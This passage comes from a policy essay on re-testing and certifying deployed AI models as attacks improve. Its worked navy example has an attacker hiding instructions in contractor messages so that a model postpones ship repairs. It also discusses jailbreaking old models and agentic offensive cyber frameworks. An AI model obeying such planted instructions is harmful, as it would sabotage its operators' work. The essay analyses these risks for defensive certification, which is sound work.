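The safety margin for a model with released weights therefore has to be large enough on the day of release. If people will use the weights for three years and methods improve fivefold a year, the margin has to be a factor of 125, before any allowance for test error. A developer who can't show a margin close to that could host the model for a year, re-test it with that year's methods, and release the weights only if enough margin is left. Researchers who want the weights would have to wait, but a bad result during that year could still stop the release.

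The operator of an isolated system, such as a military network with no internet connection, may have no quick way to install a new filter, but it controls the model and decides what the model can read, what it can do and who can use it. The operator can block inputs that outsiders write, remove the model's permission to act, or limit it to drafting suggestions instead of making decisions. These restrictions can keep the system useful while a certifier tests a replacement.

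### A patched system needs its own test

Adding a filter creates a new system, even if the model's weights stay the same, and Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole system by testing one component in isolation. A filter may work in the laboratory but be missing from one of the product's channels. It may stop the jailbreak that prompted it but not a reworded version, or block so much ordinary work that customers look for a way around it.

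Restricting a model to vetted staff also changes the system. Fewer people can attack it, but each staff account becomes more valuable to steal. Testers who assumed an anonymous attacker must instead assume a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen account.

If the patch adds no tools, the certifier can concentrate the new test on the safeguards, because the weights are the same and the earlier capability results still apply. Red-teamers should run the attack that succeeded, spend some time adapting it, and then repeat the older attacks in case the patch has reopened a gap. They should also send a sample of legitimate requests to see how many the system now refuses. In an emergency the developer can install the patch first and test it afterwards, as long as the certificate stays suspended in the meantime.

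Even the old capability results don't apply to a replacement model, so it needs a full set of tests. It also lacks the old model's record in service, which may include years of ordinary work and attacks that failed. That record is good evidence about everyday mistakes, which matter a great deal in some roles, though it doesn't show that the old model can resist new attack methods.

### A worked decision about a ship-repair system

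Suppose a navy runs a frozen model on an isolated network. The model reads messages from contractors, schedules ship repairs and orders parts. An attacker could hide instructions in a contractor's message to make the model postpone an urgent repair. A certifier approved the system two years ago because such attacks worked 5% of the time, below an agreed limit of 10%. In a re-test with current attack methods, they work 18% of the time. A fully tested replacement is six months away.

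The navy expects three attacks in those six months and thinks one successful attack in ten would cause serious harm. If it changes nothing, the chance of serious harm is about 3 × 0.18 × 0.1, or 5.4%.

The navy could restrict the system in two ways. Accepting messages only from vetted contractors would halve the number of attacks, and having an officer approve every order would catch four bad orders out of five. The navy could also switch now to a newer model that has had only a three-week test, in which hidden instructions worked 6% of the time. All these figures are invented, but a real operator would need estimates of the same quantities.

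| Choice for the next six months | Chance of serious harm from an attack |
|---|---|
| Old model, unchanged | 5.4% |
| Old model, with both restrictions | 0.5% |
| Newer model, without restrictions | 1.8% |
| Newer model, with both restrictions | 0.2% |

The table leaves out ordinary mistakes, which could make the last row a worse choice than it looks. The old model has handled 24,000 messages without a serious mistake, which rules out a serious-mistake rate above about 1 in 8,000 with 95% confidence. If the three-week test covered 600 messages without a serious mistake, it rules out only rates above 1 in 200. At 1,000 messages a month, a rate of 1 in 200 would mean 30 serious mistakes in six months, compared with fewer than one at 1 in 8,000.

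Without restrictions, switching to the newer model now would cut the risk from attacks by 3.6 percentage points, which might be worth some extra mistakes. With both restrictions in place, it would cut the risk by less than 0.4 points, so there is much less reason to hurry. On these figures, the navy should restrict the old model and run the newer one alongside it on the same messages, with no power to order anything. After six months the newer model would have a record of 6,000 messages, and the testers would have had time to attack it properly.

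The officer's approval is the weakest part of this plan. Someone who sees hundreds of good orders for every bad one may stop reading carefully. If the officer caught only one bad order in five, the risk would be 2.2%, slightly higher than if the navy switched to the newer model without restrictions. The navy can measure how many bad orders the officer catches by planting some and counting those the officer stops. Approval also delays repairs, and if those delays added more than about 4.9 percentage points of risk, the restrictions would do more harm than good.

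The navy should decide in advance when to switch the old model off altogether. If it won't accept more than a 1% chance of serious harm from an attack, six attacks in six months, twice the expected number, would put even the restricted system over that limit. Once the model is off, the navy will need people who still know how to schedule repairs by hand.

### When only an unrealistic attacker could get the result

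A re-test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. Testers may have spent a million dollars on a single attack, or had a complete description of the filters, which no outsider has. If the operator withdraws the system because of their result, its users lose a useful tool and may switch to a worse one.

A decision rule can allow for this by comparing the cost of a remedy with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a real attacker gets the dangerous result before the system leaves service, *L* the harm, *r* the share of that harm the remedy prevents, and *C* its cost. The remedy is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, which means that *p* must be above

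*C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose the harm would cost $100 million. An approval step that costs $500,000 and prevents 80% of the harm is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.6%. Withdrawing the system would cost $20 million and prevent all of the harm, so compared with doing nothing, it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 20%. Compared with the approval step, withdrawal would cost a further $19.5 million and prevent at most $20 million more harm, so it is worthwhile only if the attack is almost certain. A result from an unrealistic test can therefore justify a cheap, reversible restriction even when *p* is far too low to justify withdrawal.

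The rule is much less useful for catastrophes. If the harm would cost $100 billion, a $20 million withdrawal is worthwhile at any *p* above 0.02%. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of attack that precisely, so it is more honest to treat the threshold as a limit and ask only whether the testers' resources will stay out of every plausible attacker's reach for as long as people can use the model.

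How long people can use the model makes a large difference. If an attack costs $1 million today and the likely attackers have $10,000, the cost has to fall a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 years if it halves every year and 3.3 years if it halves every six months. The developer of a hosted model can keep the certificate, add a trigger based on the price of the attack, and retire the model before the price falls to $10,000. Downloaded weights will probably still be available by then, so the million-dollar result should count against releasing them. The result should also count against the navy's system from the start, since a hostile state can already spend that much.

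The developer should have a chance to challenge the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. A certifier could impose the least disruptive restrictions immediately and give the developer ten working days to reply. The developer might show that the testers used information no attacker could get, but merely claiming that no attacker would make the effort isn't evidence.

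### Whether old models still matter

Experts can't test a new model while they are re-testing an old one, and a serious attacker would presumably choose the new one. At the UK AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the best current models can complete cyber tasks about 34 times as long as those the best models could complete two years ago. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending themselves, says frontier progress is changing the risk for every organisation. On this view, responding to a ten-point rise in an old model's score on a hacking test would distract from testing new models.

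The argument works only if attackers can choose freely between models. Many can't, because the newest hosted models come with filters and monitoring. An open model on the attacker's own computer has neither, and the attacker pays only for computation.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, provides some evidence that attackers use such models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that organisations in several sectors had been attacked since September with "agentic offensive frameworks", which are scaffolds that people originally built to test their own defences. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of these frameworks, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. Attackers reportedly used the most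 prominent framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

The rise in attacks was fairly sudden. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had observed an increase in attacks comparable to that summer's record number of software patches. A spread of ready-made scaffolds would fit that timing, and it is the kind of change that makes a frozen model more dangerous.

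But the NCSC didn't name the models or give their ages, so the attackers may have used open models that were only weeks old. It also didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access to hosted ones, which could include the newest. It found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would lack. The tools worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. So the report supports watching open models, but it isn't evidence that two-year-old ones are a serious threat.

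In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a LessWrong post, Mcmurchie (2026) noticed how easy it was to jailbreak old models and predicts that someone in 2035 will find it trivial to jailbreak Claude Fable 5.2, or an open model of similar ability that may appear next year. Later safety work won't reach copies already in circulation, and some abilities, especially in biology, will be as deadly then as they are now.

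The post contains no measurements, and Mcmurchie describes its list of possible disasters as guesswork. Its point about biology is still good, and suggests that old abilities lose their value to attackers at different speeds. A method for breaking into a program stops working on anyone who has installed the fix, but instructions for growing a pathogen stay useful until there is a good vaccine or treatment. An old model's biology certificate is therefore worth re-testing for longer than its hacking certificate, unless the latter covers a system that can't install fixes.

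A stronger reason to re-test old models is that some are still in service. An attacker who wants to delay the navy's repairs has to deceive the model the navy uses, even if better models exist elsewhere. Newer models make this easier because they can write the hidden instructions. Hospitals, banks and armed forces may take years to replace a certified system, and until they do, the system's weaknesses matter more than its rank among current models.

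Defenders of re-testing also argue, correctly, that a harmful ability doesn't become harmless because a newer model has it too. But the benefit of restricting the old model depends on whether people can get the same help from the newer one. If anyone can download a better, cheaper model that complies with harmful requests just as readily, restricting the old one prevents almost no harm. If the newer model is hosted behind good filters, the old one may be the easiest remaining way to get that help, and restricting it could prevent a lot of harm.

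Experts should start with old models that can act inside important systems, then move to the most capable ones that people can use without supervision. An old open model that is worse than its free successors at every dangerous task can wait, perhaps with only a yearly automated check. The objection is right about most such models, but not when an operator still relies on the model's certificate.

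### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A pause in new releases can keep old models in important roles for longer. Anthropic's chief executive announced such a pause on 30 November 2026 in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Press reports conflated several measures. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the terms but says the six-week delay applies to the release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, correctly describes it as a delay in training.

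| Measure | Terms |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, with no end date |
| Main training run for the next model | Moved from November to January, and later if safety and security work falls short |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Delayed while Anthropic tests it and strengthens monitoring and controls |

None of these measures applies to the models customers already have. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remain available. Anthropic hasn't paused its smaller-scale research, and outsiders will keep developing scaffolds and jailbreaks.

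Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to any incident. The release pause had a more specific cause, which was Anthropic's finding that its classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". That judgement is about models the public can't use yet, and it doesn't imply that the classifiers are too weak for current ones. But attacks on current models will improve during the pause, so a classifier that was good enough in November may not be good enough in May. Better elicitation will also keep reducing the margins of existing models.

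None of this makes the pause a mistake, because releasing a stronger model behind inadequate filters would probably be worse and would also give attackers a better tool for writing jailbreaks. Existing models may benefit too. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it could install the improved classifiers on its current models, though the announced terms don't commit it to that. It has also given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access" to its models, so these outside testers could re-test the older ones.

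A developer that pauses its releases should re-test the models it leaves in service earlier than planned, because some of their certificates will have been based on a successor arriving on time. A customer waiting for the next Claude model to replace an ageing one no longer knows when it will arrive, and needs either a new test of the old model or a different replacement.
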